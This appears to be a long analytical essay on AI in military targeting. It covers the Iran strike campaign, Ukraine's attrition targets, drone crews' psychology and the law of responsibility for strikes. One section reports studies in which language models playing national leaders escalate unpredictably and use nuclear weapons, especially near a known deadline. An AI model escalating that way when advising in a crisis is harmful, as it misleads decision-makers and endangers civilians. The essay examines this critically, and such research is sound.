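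### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

In Iran, the United States could hit targets far faster than it could in Vietnam. It hit 1,000 targets on the first day and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), though the White House count quoted earlier covers 38 days. A ceasefire followed on 8 April and a memorandum of understanding in June. President Trump declared the deal complete, but Iran kept striking and began charging ships a toll in the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes. By late November, talks had stalled and the United States was blockading Iran by sea.

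Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" and that the war had surprised them. He said the targeting systems produce as many valuable military targets as possible but do not assess whether hitting more of them will bring success. In July, Admiral Cooper of Central Command reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet the strikes had not been enough to win.

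The best defence of the campaign compares it with the aims officials announced in its first week. Secretary of State Marco Rubio listed four: destroying Iran's air force, destroying its navy, severely reducing its ability to launch missiles, and destroying the factories that made them. The war has achieved much of this, as Homeland Security News Wire's *The Victory of Asymmetry in the Iran War* argues, although the article's overall verdict is mixed. Iran's navy has been sunk and its missile force is much weaker. The article also reports that the war killed 21 American service members and more than 1,000 Iranian civilians, and used up many interceptor missiles that the United States may need in Asia.

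Iran is also in deep economic trouble, with inflation at 89.8% and the economy forecast to shrink by 7.6% this year, according to Eurasia Review's *Will The Iranian Regime Survive?* The same article describes how quickly Iran has begun to rebuild. Defense Secretary Hegseth said in April that Iran could no longer build missiles, and Pentagon estimates suggested that the strikes had destroyed up to 90% of the industry behind its drones, missiles and navy. In November the BBC found construction under way at at least two major missile sites and twelve other bases. The strikes still set Iran back, since it has to spend money and years rebuilding what it lost, but a count of destroyed factories doesn't include later repairs.

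Critics judge the war by a longer list of aims. Turse (2026), in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump's Failed Iran War Objectives*, concluded in June that Trump had achieved none of his stated goals. One was to topple Iran's leadership, but Iran replaced its dead supreme leader with his son. Schmitt (2026), in *The Iran War*, grants that the United States won nearly every engagement but still thinks it is losing the war. Much of this disagreement is about which aims count, since a government can choose aims that match the targets it hit and its opponents can choose others.

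Shuker and Milburn have the most convincing explanation of how Iran held out. Since 2005 it had prepared a decentralised command that could keep fighting after its leaders died. It then targeted shipping, where a few attacks could hurt its enemies, and oil rose above $126 a barrel. Two officials familiar with the early planning said that Washington had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz and could probably have prevented the closure by placing warships there beforehand. The American military had named the strait as the key risk of such a war for decades, so planners had the information.

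Iran's hold on the strait has been looser than some accounts suggest. O'Connor writes in late November of the "few oil tankers" that still risk the passage. But *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of media reports, cites estimates that oil flows from the region had nearly returned to their pre-war level in October, at 15 to 16 million barrels a day. They fell to about 13 million in early November as attacks on ships increased. Part of that oil travels by pipeline to the Red Sea, so total flows can recover more than traffic through the strait does.

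The former officials in O'Connor's article say that the systems mostly did what their makers had programmed them to do, although his headline blames AI. The United States was winning battles without winning wars long before it had Maven. *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (Arquilla, 2026) complains that strategic air power failed "yet again", which makes the software a small part of an old problem. In *In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, Marcus reports a diplomat's impression that AI was useful for operations and bad at strategy. He calls his essay a hot take, and there is no public evidence that commanders asked a language model for a strategy. The stronger charge against Maven is that a fast-growing strike count made the campaign look more successful than it was, though nobody has documented how much the count influenced Trump or his commanders.

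Larry Lewis, who advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. A commander could apply this point to strategy by writing down before a campaign what the strikes should change, such as how many missiles Iran fires each week or how many ships pass safely. If those numbers had not changed after 5,000 strikes, the commander would have reason to reconsider before ordering more.

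### Fifty thousand a month

Ukraine's count is meant to help reach a goal of killing 50,000 Russians a month, which Fedorov, then defence minister, set in January 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine. President Zelensky argued in The Washington Post that at about 50,000 losses a month, Russia would lose more men than it could send as reinforcements. Janis Kluge, a researcher in Berlin, estimated in Foreign Policy's *Can Ukraine Kill Its Way to Victory?* (2026) that Russia was then recruiting 30,000 to 35,000 a month.

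This is the same idea as Westmoreland's crossover point, but with better evidence. Ukraine checks many of its hits on video, and outsiders can watch the front line. Estimates from outside the Ukrainian government also suggest that its totals are not wildly inflated. *Russian Blood and Treasure* (McCabe, 2026) put Russian losses at about 1.4 million by the middle of the year, including 450,000 dead. In November, hackers released what they said were Russian government records of about 450,100 military deaths.

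Whether Ukraine has reached its goal of 50,000 depends on whether the wounded count. The Kyiv Independent's *'One regiment a day'* (2026) gives the General Staff's count of Russian losses as 54,400 in October and 68,104 in November. Both figures include the wounded, but Fedorov had spoken of killing. Tannehill's *What Record Russian Losses Mean* (2026) says Ukraine has achieved its goal, but it treats the 50,000 as casualties. If 62% of the losses were permanent, as Ukrainian intelligence estimates for 2026, about 34,000 Russians died or went missing in October and 42,000 in November.

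The distinction matters because a wounded soldier may return to duty. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that only irrecoverable losses (the dead, most of the missing, and those left unfit to serve) show what an army can still do. Fakti.bg's *Heavy losses for the Russian army* (2026) reports Ukrainian estimates that Russia recruited about 338,000 people in the first ten months of the year, or 33,800 a month, and that about 20% of its wounded return to service. The rough calculation in the table uses these estimates and assumes that recruitment and the share of permanent losses were the same every month.

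| Period | Reported losses per month | Change in Russian troops if all wounded return | Change if 20% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to October, average | 38,000 | +10,200 | −1,300 |
| October | 54,400 | about 0 | −16,500 |
| November | 68,104 | −8,400 | −29,100 |

Even by Ukraine's figures, Russia could roughly replace its losses for most of the year, though probably not in November. Tannehill puts the Russian force in Ukraine at about 720,000, so losing 29,100 in one month would be a loss of about 4%. If recruits need months of training, or commanders keep some of them elsewhere, the force at the front would shrink faster.

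Analysts disagree about what would follow. Gian Gentile and Andrew Radin, who wrote RAND's July commentary, believe attrition is already working. They point to Russia's weakening economy and the collapse of the German army in 1918 after four years of heavy losses. But they concede that Russia was losing over 300 soldiers a day, nearly as many as the Americans lost in that entire week of Tet, and that this provoked little effective opposition at home.

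Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment told The Washington Post that Russia could not build up reserves at this rate of loss, but that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst in Vienna, agreed that Russia was probably losing more men than it recruited, but still expected it not to run out. Both spoke in the spring, before the autumn records.

Russia can also respond by changing how it fights. Tannehill thinks Russia has largely given up on forcing its way through the fortified cities of Donetsk and hopes to make Ukraine sue for peace by destroying its power and heating over the winter. If so, Ukraine could meet its target every month and still lose the war because of the damage to its power and heating. According to Fakti.bg's *Bloomberg*, Mark Champion of Bloomberg Opinion doubts that a shortage of soldiers would persuade Putin to stop, because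 the Kremlin treats anything short of complete victory as a defeat.

A high count can also mean that Russia is attacking more. Re:Russia estimated in May that another 200,000 men would probably not give Russia a breakthrough, but could raise its losses from 30,000 a month to 45,000 or 50,000. Ukraine would then reach its target because it was facing a bigger army. In Vietnam, too, the enemy could affect the count, since the communists could lower it by fighting less.

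The target excludes Ukraine's own losses. Digi24's *Cât timp mai poate Ucraina să continue războiul* reports a calculation by the journalist Ben Aris that, in the worst case, Ukraine would run out of available combat troops in November 2028 and Russia would get into serious difficulty a year later. Aris presents this as a scenario rather than a forecast, and small changes in losses or recruitment alter the dates a lot. An attacker-to-defender loss ratio that looks excellent can still be too low for the side with fewer people.

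Fedorov's plan also called for 200 Russians killed for each square kilometre Russia takes, a number that gets less attention. By Ukraine's count, Russia seized about 86 square kilometres in October, or roughly 390 dead or missing for each one. Ukraine took back slightly more land than that in the same month. Losses per square kilometre are a better measure than the monthly total because they take into account territory, which both sides want, and because sending more men doesn't raise the figure if those men also take more ground.

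The 50,000 goal is easier to defend than Iran's 13,000 targets because it comes with a prediction that can turn out wrong. If losses stay at the November level and the Russian force is no smaller by next summer, the loss counts or the recruitment figures are badly wrong. If the force shrinks and Russia keeps fighting anyway, the theory about Putin was wrong even though the arithmetic was right.

### Language models in simulated crises

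Armed forces have long used war games to explore how an opponent might react. Researchers now have language models play the leaders, partly to learn what advice such models might give in a crisis.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had copies of one language model control eight imaginary countries. They ran the experiment with five models in turn, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose from 27 actions, ranging from opening talks to a nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no conflict.

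All five models tended to escalate, often in sudden, hard-to-predict jumps, and several built up arms even in the peaceful scenario. Nuclear attacks were rare. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which makes it unsuitable for advising military staff.

The size of the escalation depends partly on the scoring. The researchers gave a nuclear attack 60 points, other violence 28, non-violent escalation 12 and posturing 4, and deducted 2 points for a step towards peace. A country that committed 15 acts of posturing therefore scored the same as one that launched a nuclear weapon, and it would have taken 30 peaceful steps to cancel either. The weights are defensible, but readers can't tell from a rising average alone whether the models chose more threats or more violence.

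Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 two-sided nuclear crises against one another. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none chose to make a concession or surrender.

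GPT-5.2 was restrained in war games without a fixed end and won none of them. When it knew that the game would end on a certain turn, it escalated sharply and won 75%. A player who is behind on the last turn loses nothing by taking a huge risk, because the game ends before the aftermath, in which millions of people would be dead. Part of the model's apparent willingness to start a nuclear war is therefore a sensible response to an artificial ending. The result is still worrying, because a president in a real crisis may also tell an AI adviser that there is a deadline.

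Neither study included human participants, so neither can show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders would have been. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) made that comparison with 214 national-security experts, who worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models, which were older than Payne's, broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive, and they differed on particular actions. When a model simulated the discussion within a team, the simulated players got along unrealistically well. Describing all of them as pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, did not significantly change the result.

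That last finding is a warning for any military staff that wants to use software to play the enemy, because a model that gives much the same answer for a pacifist and a sociopath will probably also do so for a cautious Iranian commander and a reckless one.

The nuclear percentages are of little use to a real staff, because nobody proposes to let a model choose from a list of attacks without a person in between. The models' sensitivity to wording probably does carry over to real planning. A staff can easily test for it by asking the same question with and without a deadline, or by replacing "defeat the enemy" with "defend the island". If the recommendation changes from a blockade to a missile strike, the officers know that it depended on their phrasing.

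### Battle plans from software

Writing a battle plan is a narrower task than running a crisis, and software does better at it. The US Air Force has compared software with people in a series of experiments called DASH, in which teams had to produce "courses of action", or outline plans for dealing with a given threat. In one 2025 experiment, software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to produce three. Major General Robert Claude, who described the result, added that not all of the software's plans were workable.

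In a later experiment in the series, the Air Force reported that the best software was up to 90% faster than people and that 97% of its plans were viable. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. These figures compare the best program with people in general, and the best human team may have done much better than 48%. "Viable" means that a plan respects constraints such as fuel, range and the weapons available, so even a plan to bomb 60 empty barracks could qualify.

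For *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army Research Laboratory had language models plan a battle in a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II. The models produced plans in seconds and did well on the mission score, but their plans lost more friendly units than those of rival methods. Whether the plans were good depends on how much weight a commander gives to losing soldiers, and the score used a weight set in advance.

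Some officers worry instead that software will be too cautious. Antonio Salinas and David Gioe, in the West Point collection, think that it would have advised Eisenhower to wait for better weather in June 1944. They also acknowledge the weakness of such examples, because people remember the gambles that worked and forget those that failed, such as the Gallipoli landings of 1915. Better information can also make a commander bolder. Eisenhower went ahead because his forecasters, using Atlantic weather data that the Germans lacked, had found a 36-hour break in the storm.

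The strongest case for these tools is that human staffs consider too few options. A tired team with 16 minutes will write down three plans, which may all be versions of what it did last time. Software can add plans that nobody on the team likes and predict the enemy's response to each. A commander can reject nearly all of them and still benefit from one that exposes a bad assumption. If a program had been asked before the war with Iran to list twenty ways Iran might respond, it would very likely have included closing the strait. Officers already knew of that possibility, so the list would have helped only if their leaders had read it.

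Lipsky suggests that officers first learn to write plans without AI, and that the Army then give them deliberately faulty models in exercises to see who notices. Reading plans takes time, as checking targets does. An officer who spent ten minutes on each of 30 plans would need five hours.

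## How killing through a screen affects the people who do it

Drone crews often see people die, and in detail, but on a screen, and critics have long worried about how this affects them. In a 2010 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Philip Alston, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, warned that operators could develop a "'Playstation' mentality to killing" because they sit thousands of miles from the battlefield and work entirely through computer screens and an audio feed. He described this as a risk, without evidence that it had happened, and asked governments to train operators who had never faced battle to respect the law of war.

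Alston also worried about policymakers and commanders. He expected them to stretch the rules on who may be killed, because drones make it easier to kill without risk to their own side. That danger would remain even if every pilot were conscientious.

### How detachment is supposed to work

Psychologists call the ways people stop applying their own moral standards to their actions moral disengagement. *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023) explains how weapons software might encourage it, building on the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman. In 1973, Kelman asked how ordinary people come to take part in mass killing. He thought hatred mattered less than the conditions that weaken people's normal inhibitions: authorization, routinization and dehumanization.

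Authorization means that someone with authority has approved the killing, so the person doing it no longer feels that the decision is theirs. Renic and Schwarz think a computer can have the same effect on staff who don't understand its calculations and assume its answers are better than their own. Routinization divides the killing into small technical tasks. Each team member concentrates on doing one task well and rarely has to ask whether the killing as a whole is right.

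Dehumanization can begin with the way a system records people. An American intelligence source quoted by Renic and Schwarz recalled that analysts tracking a man for a drone strike stopped using his name and referred to him as a "selector", the term for a phone number or other identifier that they followed.

Rewards can add to the pressure. An American medic who served in Vietnam said the body count had given soldiers an incentive to kill and damaged their values. Al-Majdalani fears that Ukraine's points system could likewise distort crews' judgement.

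Renic and Schwarz mainly discuss fully autonomous weapons, but in Tank's *Elke Schwarz*, Schwarz extends the argument to software that proposes targets to a person. The Israeli officer's 20-second checks of Lavender's targets fit this argument well.

The history they use is weaker evidence. Their examples include colonial wars and the Nazi camps, though they say they do not equate autonomous weapons with genocide. In those cases the people in charge wanted mass killing and built a system to carry it out. The examples show how a system can help people kill without restraint, but not that a similar system would remove restraint in an army whose leaders wanted to keep it.

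### What Milgram's experiments suggest

Stanley Milgram's experiments of the early 1960s tested distance and shared responsibility separately. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man a stronger electric shock each time he answered a question wrongly. The shocks were fake, and the man was an actor.

When the man sat in another room and the volunteers heard only his pounding on the wall, 26 of 40 continued to the strongest shock. When they could hear his protests, 25 of 40 did. The number fell to 16 of 40 when the man was in the same room, and to 12 of 40 when the volunteers had to hold his hand on a metal plate. In another version, someone else pressed the switch while the volunteer did a minor task, and 37 of 40 continued to the end. Handing over the switch raised obedience by about as much as moving the man out of the room.

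These results support two parts of the theory, but they apply only imperfectly to war. Milgram's victim was an innocent man asking to be released, while a drone pilot usually attacks an armed enemy who may kill the pilot's friends. Some volunteers also suspected that the shocks were fake.

Drones separate physical distance from visibility, which Milgram changed together. His volunteers could see the victim clearly only when he was near, but an FPV pilot may be ten kilometres away and still see a man's face through a camera a metre from it. If seeing the victim restrains people, an FPV drone may restore some of the restraint that artillery removed, but the camera will help much less if physical presence matters more.

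### What American drone crews report

Researchers in the United States have mostly studied the crews' mental health, which is easier to measure than their attitude to killing. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the diagnoses of Air Force drone pilots with those of pilots of crewed aircraft, as Psychiatric News (2013) reported. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators* (Nelson, Wilson and Kurina, 2022) used Army medical records. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) examined symptoms instead of diagnoses. *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues, 2019) also examined symptoms, in crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event.

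| Study | People studied | Result for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) |
|---|---|---|
| Otto and Webber, in Psychiatric News | 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft, 2003–2011 | No significant difference after adjustment |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2014 | 1,084 Air Force drone operators | 4.3% had moderate to extreme symptoms |
| Chappelle and colleagues, 2019 | 715 Air Force drone crew members | 6.15% met the symptom criteria |
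| Nelson and colleagues | 2,856 drone operators among 678,548 enlisted soldiers, 2012–2014 | 34% lower risk of a diagnosis after adjustment |

In the 2013 comparison, drone pilots had 60% more mental-health problems than the other pilots before any adjustment, according to Time. The gap was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for age, deployments, time in service and earlier mental-health problems. The adjustment is sensible unless drone work caused some of those earlier problems, in which case it would hide part of the harm.

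Medical records probably miss many cases. The 4.3% with symptoms in 2014 compares with about 1% in official records, according to the Center for Deployment Psychology's *By the Numbers* (2014). Symptoms on a questionnaire are not a diagnosis, but pilots have a reason to avoid one, since it can stop them from flying. They may also expect little sympathy. *A Playstation Mentality to Killing?* (Molenkamp, Weerdesteijn and Smeulers, 2024) draws on interviews with 11 people with insight into drone units in the United States, the Netherlands and Israel, including scholars and a therapist. The interviewees thought drone pilots did suffer from their work, and that their distance from the battlefield made stigma more likely.

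Even the higher survey figures are well below the 10–18% reported for troops returning from deployment. The Army result is also consistent with a lower risk. Drone operators who took a PTSD questionnaire scored about the same as other soldiers who took it, after adjustment, but operators were 35% less likely to take it. Nelson and colleagues accounted for this difference when they compared diagnoses and still found a lower risk among operators, which they couldn't explain.

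Air Force records for 2003 to mid-2019 show fewer PTSD diagnoses among drone pilots than in other Air Force jobs, but about a third more among the camera operators and intelligence coordinators on their crews.

A low rate of PTSD could mean that the screen made killing feel unreal, or that the crews cared deeply but nobody was shooting at them. The rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

In the 2019 survey, crew members were more likely to have PTSD symptoms if they had seen more events in which bystanders died, or if they felt they shared responsibility for a bystander's death. Working in a team had not removed the sense of responsibility for at least some of them. PTSD may also make people blame themselves more, which could explain part of the link. The odds of symptoms were also higher among those who worked 51 hours a week or more.

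The US defence act for 2026 requires a new study of drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them, according to the Special Operations Association of America's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*. The study must cover PTSD, depression, burnout and moral injury, which is the lasting distress of having done or witnessed something that violates one's values.

### What Ukrainian pilots report

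Ukrainian pilots work in very different conditions from the operators Alston described. They are close enough to the front for Russian forces to hunt them, and many had fought on the ground before they flew drones. A team from the support organisation Veteran Hub interviewed 39 former drone operators for *UAV Operators' Return to Civilian Life* (Skorokhod, Zlobina and Kudelia, 2026). Thirty-two of the operators had flown strike missions, and 27 had earlier combat experience.

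When researchers asked veterans directly whether hitting a target was like a computer game, the veterans said no, though some said the pictures looked similar. The researchers had expected the screen to make combat feel less real. One man described stepping outside and seeing on the horizon the power line his drone had just passed. Another said that crews shared a radio channel with the infantry, and that the screams and news of deaths kept them grounded even in a warm basement.

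A pilot can know that the man on the screen is real and still feel nothing about killing him. A veteran who had also fought as an infantryman said that killing with small arms left you shaking, while killing with a drone did not feel the same. Some of his colleagues enjoyed "this game". Another veteran recalled killing in anger at first, then with such excitement that he would not drink his morning coffee until he had killed someone, and finally with apathy. One man treated each strike as "just another tick in a report" and thought he would have lost his mind otherwise.

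These accounts closely match what Kelman called routinization and dehumanization. Yet the pilots steered by hand at people they could see, and they said the numbness grew with repeated killing or protected them from it. Infantrymen who kill often may become numb too. The study had no infantry comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the screen.

Skorokhod and colleagues found no grounds to conclude that striking the enemy had by itself done much harm to the pilots' mental health. The veterans often found it harder to watch their own soldiers die when they could do nothing, or to search for bodies and recognise a friend. This finding warrants some caution because only seven of the veterans had never flown strikes, and the interviewers deliberately avoided detailed questions about traumatic experiences. All the veterans had also volunteered for the army, and most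 had been interested in drones.

The clearest evidence about judgement comes from cases where civilians were nearby. One veteran said his unit could have hit a building with Russian soldiers inside but held back because civilians were sheltering in the basement. Others recalled attacks that went ahead with civilians in the area, on the grounds that the brigade had to protect its infantry. Pilots often did not make these decisions alone, and commanders had a rule against strikes that endangered civilians, so the need for authorization can restrain a pilot as well as permit him to kill.

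Signs of distress, such as nightmares, are a poor guide to whether a pilot attacks too readily. To measure judgement, researchers could show pilots the same set of ambiguous videos at the start of their service and again after a hundred strikes, and compare how often they would attack.

Ukraine's points system has a mixed effect on how drone crews see the enemy. The Washington Post described a video that showed a dead soldier's face rather than hiding him behind data, although the image then served as proof for a claim for points. Crews also earn more points for taking a prisoner than for killing a soldier, which can encourage mercy.

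### Gamers and simulators

Armed forces used games for recruitment and training long before Ukraine awarded points for hits. Gamers are attractive recruits because they already know how to steer something on a screen with their thumbs. Early in the full-scale war, some Ukrainian commanders chose future pilots simply because they were young or knew about computers. A 25-year-old veteran told Skorokhod's team that his commander approached him and a machine gunner who had worked in IT because many of the others were miners aged 35 to 40.

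For *World's Best Combat Drone Pilots* (2026), Kyiv Post interviewed nine top pilots, aged 20 to 53, at a competition in May. They stressed practice and adaptation over a gaming background, and thought almost any type of person could become an ace through hard work. But interviews with successful pilots can't show whether gamers learn faster or drop out less often.

Much of a drone operator's job has little to do with steering. Operators may have to watch a quiet landscape for hours and notice a small change, keep several units informed by radio, repair equipment and handle explosives. Some have crossed mined ground to recover a lost drone. Gaming may help with hand control and quick reactions, but a patient person with mechanical skills could be better at the other tasks.

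Simulators have a clearer advantage, because a trainee can crash a hundred times without destroying a drone and repeat the last seconds of an approach until the movements become automatic. But a trainee who has hit a thousand simulated soldiers may never have practised breaking off an attack. To provide the training Alston asked for, instructors could include civilians and surrendering soldiers in the exercises and fail anyone who hits them.

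It is harder to establish whether games change a pilot's attitude to killing. One of the Ukrainian veterans set himself challenges with different weapons and more difficult locations, which Skorokhod and colleagues describe as a kind of gamification. But he did this at the front, to improve his skill and reputation, and they do not trace it to computer games he had played. The aces told Kyiv Post that they slept well because they considered their hits a necessary defence. Their belief in the cause may explain this better than their use of a controller.

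### When the pilot no longer steers the last seconds

Once the link drops, a pilot using terminal guidance can no longer call off the attack. The Austrian colonel Markus Reisner points out in 24ur (2026) that a human pilot can hesitate or change his mind at the last moment, and he doubts that a machine will ever be capable of mercy. Christof Heyns, a legal scholar whom Renic and Schwarz quote, similarly objected that fully autonomous weapons give their victims no chance, however small, of appealing to the enemy's humanity.

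The roboticist Ron Arkin sees an advantage in removing emotion from combat. In his view, a machine would not seek revenge or become angry or frightened, and it could stop killing as soon as killing became unlawful. *War criminality* (2022), by Article 36, a group that wants to ban some autonomous weapons, quotes this summary of his position to contest it.

Arkin is right that people are often cruel. Some of the Ukrainian veterans enlisted mainly for revenge. Nazar Bokhii, a soldier who lost both hands to a Russian drone, recalled in the BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them* that his own unit had used the buzzing of its drones to frighten Russian soldiers into the open. The drone crews could see how terrified the men were.

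Renic and Schwarz answer that calm, organised killing has often been worse than killing in a rage. Arkin's argument also has a practical problem when applied to terminal guidance. The pilot still chooses the target and can still choose it in anger, and the software removes only his chance to reconsider. A fully autonomous drone takes that choice away from the pilot, but an angry commander can still send it to a petrol station in a city.

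A drone's lack of anger also does little to protect a surrendering soldier if its software can't recognise raised hands. Suppose that pilots would turn away from ten of 1,000 attacks at the last moment because they saw a civilian or someone surrendering. If 30% of guided drones lost their link before that moment, about three of those ten attacks would go ahead. With fully autonomous drones that recognised neither civilians nor surrender, all ten would go ahead. These drones would also kill anyone whom a vengeful pilot would have killed after he surrendered. Arkin's case therefore depends on how well the software recognises what people are doing, as well as on its lack of emotion.

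Some supporters say autonomous weapons would spare soldiers the burden of killing. That may be true for an operator who marks a vehicle and never sees the result. But an operator may also be watching through a second drone when a child walks towards the target and nobody can stop the attack. Ukrainian veterans who watched their own men die described that kind of helplessness as one of the worst parts of the work.

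Operators who seldom make the final decision may also get worse at it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) extends Renic and Schwarz's argument to this "moral deskilling". This is a prediction, but a force could guard against it by making pilots practise calling off attacks while they still have a link to the drone. Ukraine's points system could both worsen and limit the deskilling. It rewards hits made with AI guidance, but it also rewards taking prisoners, which a unit can do only if someone can still hold the drone back when a soldier raises his hands.

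## Who is responsible for a strike and what the rules require

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack, whatever software they use. The same duties apply to an officer who approves a name on a list, a pilot who marks a building for a drone and a commander who sends a machine to search an area. Most legal disputes over AI in targeting concern the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution.

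### What an attacker has to judge

The rule of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objects. A program can recognise a lorry, but the lorry's legal status depends on what people are using it for. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt about his status. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts many of its rules. No treaty states how sure an attacker must be. An officer who knows that a building has a 17% chance of being military clearly can't attack it, but lawyers could disagree about whether he may attack one with an 80% chance.

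Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate the harm, as the Israeli model of emptied sectors did in Gaza, but there is no common unit for comparing civilian deaths with a destroyed launcher. A standing limit of 20 civilian deaths per junior militant fixes the comparison before anyone knows who the target is or what killing him would achieve. Lawyers judge the decision by what the commander could reasonably expect at the time, so a strike that kills many civilians can look lawful if the estimate was low and it was reasonable to trust it.

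Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* sets out two parts of the duty of precaution. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so better software should raise the standard. Staff in 1991 could not compare 10,000 target entries with that week's satellite images. If a program can do this overnight, a force has much less excuse for skipping it.

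The duty to cancel a strike is hard to meet when a drone has lost its link, because nobody can call it back. The people who launch it can comply only by choosing a target, place and time where little is likely to change. The Red Cross similarly worries that users who can't predict or limit an autonomous weapon's effects will struggle to obey the rules that protect civilians, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

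### Where responsibility thins out

Suppose a missile destroys a clinic that a military database still lists as a barracks. Everyone involved had some control over the outcome but also has a defence.

| Person or body | What they controlled | Their likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst who made the entry | The label, ten years ago | It was correct then |
| Software company | How the program ranks and displays entries | The customer supplies the data |
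| Reviewer | Whether the proposal went forward | The file was complete and nothing looked wrong |
| Commander | The pace, the staffing and the final decision | Trained staff had vetted the target |
| State | The rules, the budget and any payment to victims | Its forces made an honest mistake |

All five defences may be true. Palantir gave a version of the company's answer after the strike on the school in Minab.

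Criminal law doesn't help much with such a case. Prosecutors of war crimes generally have to show that someone meant to attack civilians or, in some courts, recklessly ignored the risk, and nobody in the example did either. The state must answer for its forces' breaches of the law even when no individual is guilty of a crime. But victims can rarely find a court that will hear a claim against a foreign state, and a mistake made after every feasible check isn't a breach.

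Reviewers are the easiest people to blame because their names are on the approvals, but they are also under pressure to agree. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" for this reason in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* Officers share the blame for approving a bad proposal with the software and the staff who prepared it, but must explain alone why they rejected a good one.

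### The responsibility gap and the reply to it

Some philosophers and lawyers argue that complex software creates a "responsibility gap", in which it is hard to identify anyone to hold accountable for serious harm. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) cites several works on the problem, including one from 2007 in which the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied it to autonomous weapons. He argued that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. In his view, the programmers can't fairly answer for a machine that acts in ways they could not predict, especially if they warned the buyer. The commander didn't choose the victim, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use such weapons.

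His argument works less well when a commander knowingly takes the risk. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, has described an attack near Bakhmut in about 2024 by ten drones with no video link and no human oversight. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said of such a drone. People who flew other drones in afterwards found that the attack had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovskyy's account is the only evidence for this attack. If it had killed a farmer, whoever chose the area and launch time would have been responsible, because that person knew the drones would attack anyone they detected.

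The argument is stronger for a weapon that passed thousands of careful tests and then attacked an ambulance for a reason nobody foresaw. But a bomb with a hidden fault can also kill people without anyone being to blame, and few would call every such bomb immoral.

Kahn replies that militaries already assign responsibility when ships run aground and aircraft crash, and that they will write similar rules for autonomous systems. A captain can lose his command over a grounding even if he was asleep, because he was responsible for training the crew and organising the watch. A commander likewise decides how many targets the staff must review in a day and which checks they may skip.

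This is a good answer for discipline, but command responsibility in criminal law is much narrower. It covers commanders who knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. If the reviewer in the clinic example made an honest mistake, no subordinate committed a crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

Armed forces also have less reason to investigate a mistaken strike than a ship running aground. A navy can see its damaged ship and wants to avoid losing another. The victims of a strike are usually foreigners, and the attacker may never learn who they were. After the Kabul strike of 2021, the Pentagon disciplined nobody. For software that recommends targets, the accountability gap therefore seems to exist mostly because armed forces rarely use the powers they have to investigate and discipline.

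### Directive 3000.09 and its missing update

Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first American policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The version in force is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is deliberately flexible. Sailors facing ten missiles in half a minute can't approve every shot, while people hunting a suspect in a town may have all day, so a single rule wouldn't suit both. But this flexibility also means critics can hardly ever prove that a weapon fails to meet the standard. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

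The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get more input from an operator. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary can waive this review in urgent cases, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records a new legal provision on notification of such waivers. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the senior review, so drones that have only terminal guidance are exempt.

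President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version.

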